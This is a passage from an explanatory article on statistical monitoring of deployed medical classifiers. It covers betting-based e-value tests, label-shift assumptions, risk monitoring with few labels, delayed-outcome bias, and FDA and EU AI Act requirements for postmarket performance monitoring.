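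w(y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ w(y′) p(y′ | x), summed over the classes y′.

This is the probability that the corrected classifier gave to the true outcome, divided by the probability that the original classifier gave it. The clinic's wealth grows when the corrected classifier predicts better. For a planned correction to a prevalence of 0.40, the weights are 2 for the diseased and 0.75 for the healthy, which gives these multipliers:

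| Score | Patient is diseased | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 1.83 | 0.69 |
| High | 1.33 | 0.50 |

In target A, if label shift holds, wealth reaches 20 after about 44 labeled patients.

Reaching 20 is no evidence that label shift holds. The logarithm of the e-value is log w(y) − log Z(x), so its average is

Σ q(y) log w(y) − average of log Z(x) over the target.

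The first term depends only on the true prevalence and the second only on the unlabeled inputs. The average growth does not depend on how the scores are distributed within each class. The next table applies this to the hidden violations from earlier.

| What happened in target A | True prevalence | Labels needed for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.40 | about 44 |
| Drifts in both classes cancel | 0.40 | about 44 |
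| The classes become indistinguishable | 0.40 | about 44 |
| New definition of the disease | 0.46 | about 23 |
| A fifth of the diseased look healthy | 0.50 | about 18 |

The test confirms the correction fastest in the last row, where label shift does not hold and the corrected prevalence is ten percentage points too low. Even there, the corrected classifier predicts better than the source classifier, which assumes a prevalence of 0.20. To check label shift, the clinic still needs to compare scores within each class, as in the previous section.

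The paper's experiments are all simulations with a regression model that predicts a normal distribution for each outcome. When the null hypothesis was true, the test wrongly confirmed the correction within 200 outcomes in 3.25% of runs. When the correction was exactly right, the test confirmed it within 50 outcomes in 96.3% of runs, compared with 99.3% for a standard test designed for that sample size.

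The false alarm guarantee depends on good predictions from the source model. False confirmations rose to 36% when the outcomes had twice the variance the model predicted, and to 91% when they had four times the variance. A clinic should therefore check the classifier's calibration on held-out source cases first.

*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) extends the method to other corrections and gives more examples of misleading confirmations. In one simulation, a correction twice as large as the true change was no better on average than the uncorrected model, but the test confirmed it in 82% of runs. A correction for greater variance can also be confirmed because the mean has changed, even if the variance has not. If wealth falls below 1/20, the user can reject the correction in favor of the source model. If wealth stays between 1/20 and the limit for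 confirmation, the result is inconclusive.

### Adding unlabeled cases to the bets

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* uses unlabeled cases to get more power from a few labels. To test whether a prevalence has risen, the method repeats these steps:

1. Collect a small labeled batch and a larger unlabeled batch.
2. Train a model on the labeled batch and use it to predict the missing labels.
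3. Give the predictions a positive score that increases with the number of predicted positives.
4. Draw many artificial pairs of batches from the null distribution, and train and score a model on each pair.
5. Divide the real score by the average of all the scores, including the real one.

Under the null hypothesis, the real batches are statistically interchangeable with the artificial ones, so the result in step 5 averages 1 and is an e-value. This remains true even if the model predicts badly.

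However, the conclusion about prevalence is valid only under label shift, because the method assumes the class-conditional distributions stay fixed. As with the first section's test for moved priors, a new scanner could therefore produce a result that looks like a change in prevalence.

In simulations, the researchers tested for a rise in prevalence from 0.50 to 0.52, with 15 labeled cases and either 30 or 135 unlabeled ones per step. Adding their bets to existing tests helped most when the inputs were only weakly related to the labels. They also compared two language models on mathematics questions, using a third model's answers to judge which responses were correct. Label shift here means that the judge is equally accurate for both models, so it would be violated if the judge accepted wrong answers from one model more often than from the other.

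In practice, users have to estimate the null distribution from data. The paper proves that estimation error can raise the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true null distributions of all the data so far. That distance can only grow as data accumulate, so a source sample large enough for a month of monitoring may be too small for several years.

Users who care mainly about errors can monitor the error rate directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates it with the previous section's prediction-powered correction, using a few true labels from every batch. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the source error rate plus a tolerance. Its false alarm guarantee doesn't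 require label shift or accurate predicted labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods without target labels need assumptions about calibration that are hard to check.

Averaging over the whole deployment can delay an alarm. In the running example, the source error rate is 0.16. Suppose it stays there for 52 weeks and then rises to 0.34, as it does when drifts in both classes cancel. With a tolerance of 0.05, the average doesn't exceed the limit of 0.21 until more than 20 weeks later, even without sampling error. An alarm can also occur while label shift still holds, because the change in prevalence in target A alone would raise the error rate to 0.22.

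### Outcomes that arrive late

Some classifiers predict events months or years ahead. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that labels may be unavailable altogether in such cases. If the labels do arrive later, the clinic can continue the unlabeled test while it waits and place the labeled bets once it has them.

The order in which outcomes arrive affects the result. A positive biopsy may confirm a disease within days, while declaring a patient healthy may take a year of follow-up, so early outcomes will come mostly from diseased patients. Every diseased outcome in the multiplier table above increases the clinic's wealth. If only diseased outcomes arrive at first, about seven are enough to confirm the planned correction, even if nothing has changed since the source data were collected.

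The clinic can avoid this bias by giving every patient the same follow-up period, such as 90 days, and defining the outcome as a diagnosis within that period. It then adds patients to the test in the order the classifier scored them. With a 90-day period, a drift won't appear in the labeled results until at least 90 days after it begins.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has encouraged monitoring, but much of its recent material consists of requests for comment or possible approaches. Draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* recommends that manufacturers have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to identify and respond to changes in performance. The quoted recommendation doesn't mention labeled outcomes.

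FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covers methods for measuring real-world performance, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. It also includes questions about how manufacturers use clinical outcomes and what triggers a closer evaluation. The document explicitly sets no regulatory expectations, so it does not require labels or any particular test.

In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for relying more on monitoring afterward. That would make undetected drift more harmful. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither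 draft guidance nor policy. Guidance may follow, since Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

Once the high-risk rules of the European Union's AI Act apply, Article 72 will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The article doesn't specify that these data must include true labels.

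Some manufacturers think existing duties are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* lists duties that industry groups cite, including monitoring feedback, handling complaints and controlling products that don't meet requirements. Complaints can reveal individual errors, but they are a poor substitute for an audit sample. A patient wrongly classified as healthy may not learn of the mistake for months, and the patients who do complain are not a random sample of those with the disease.
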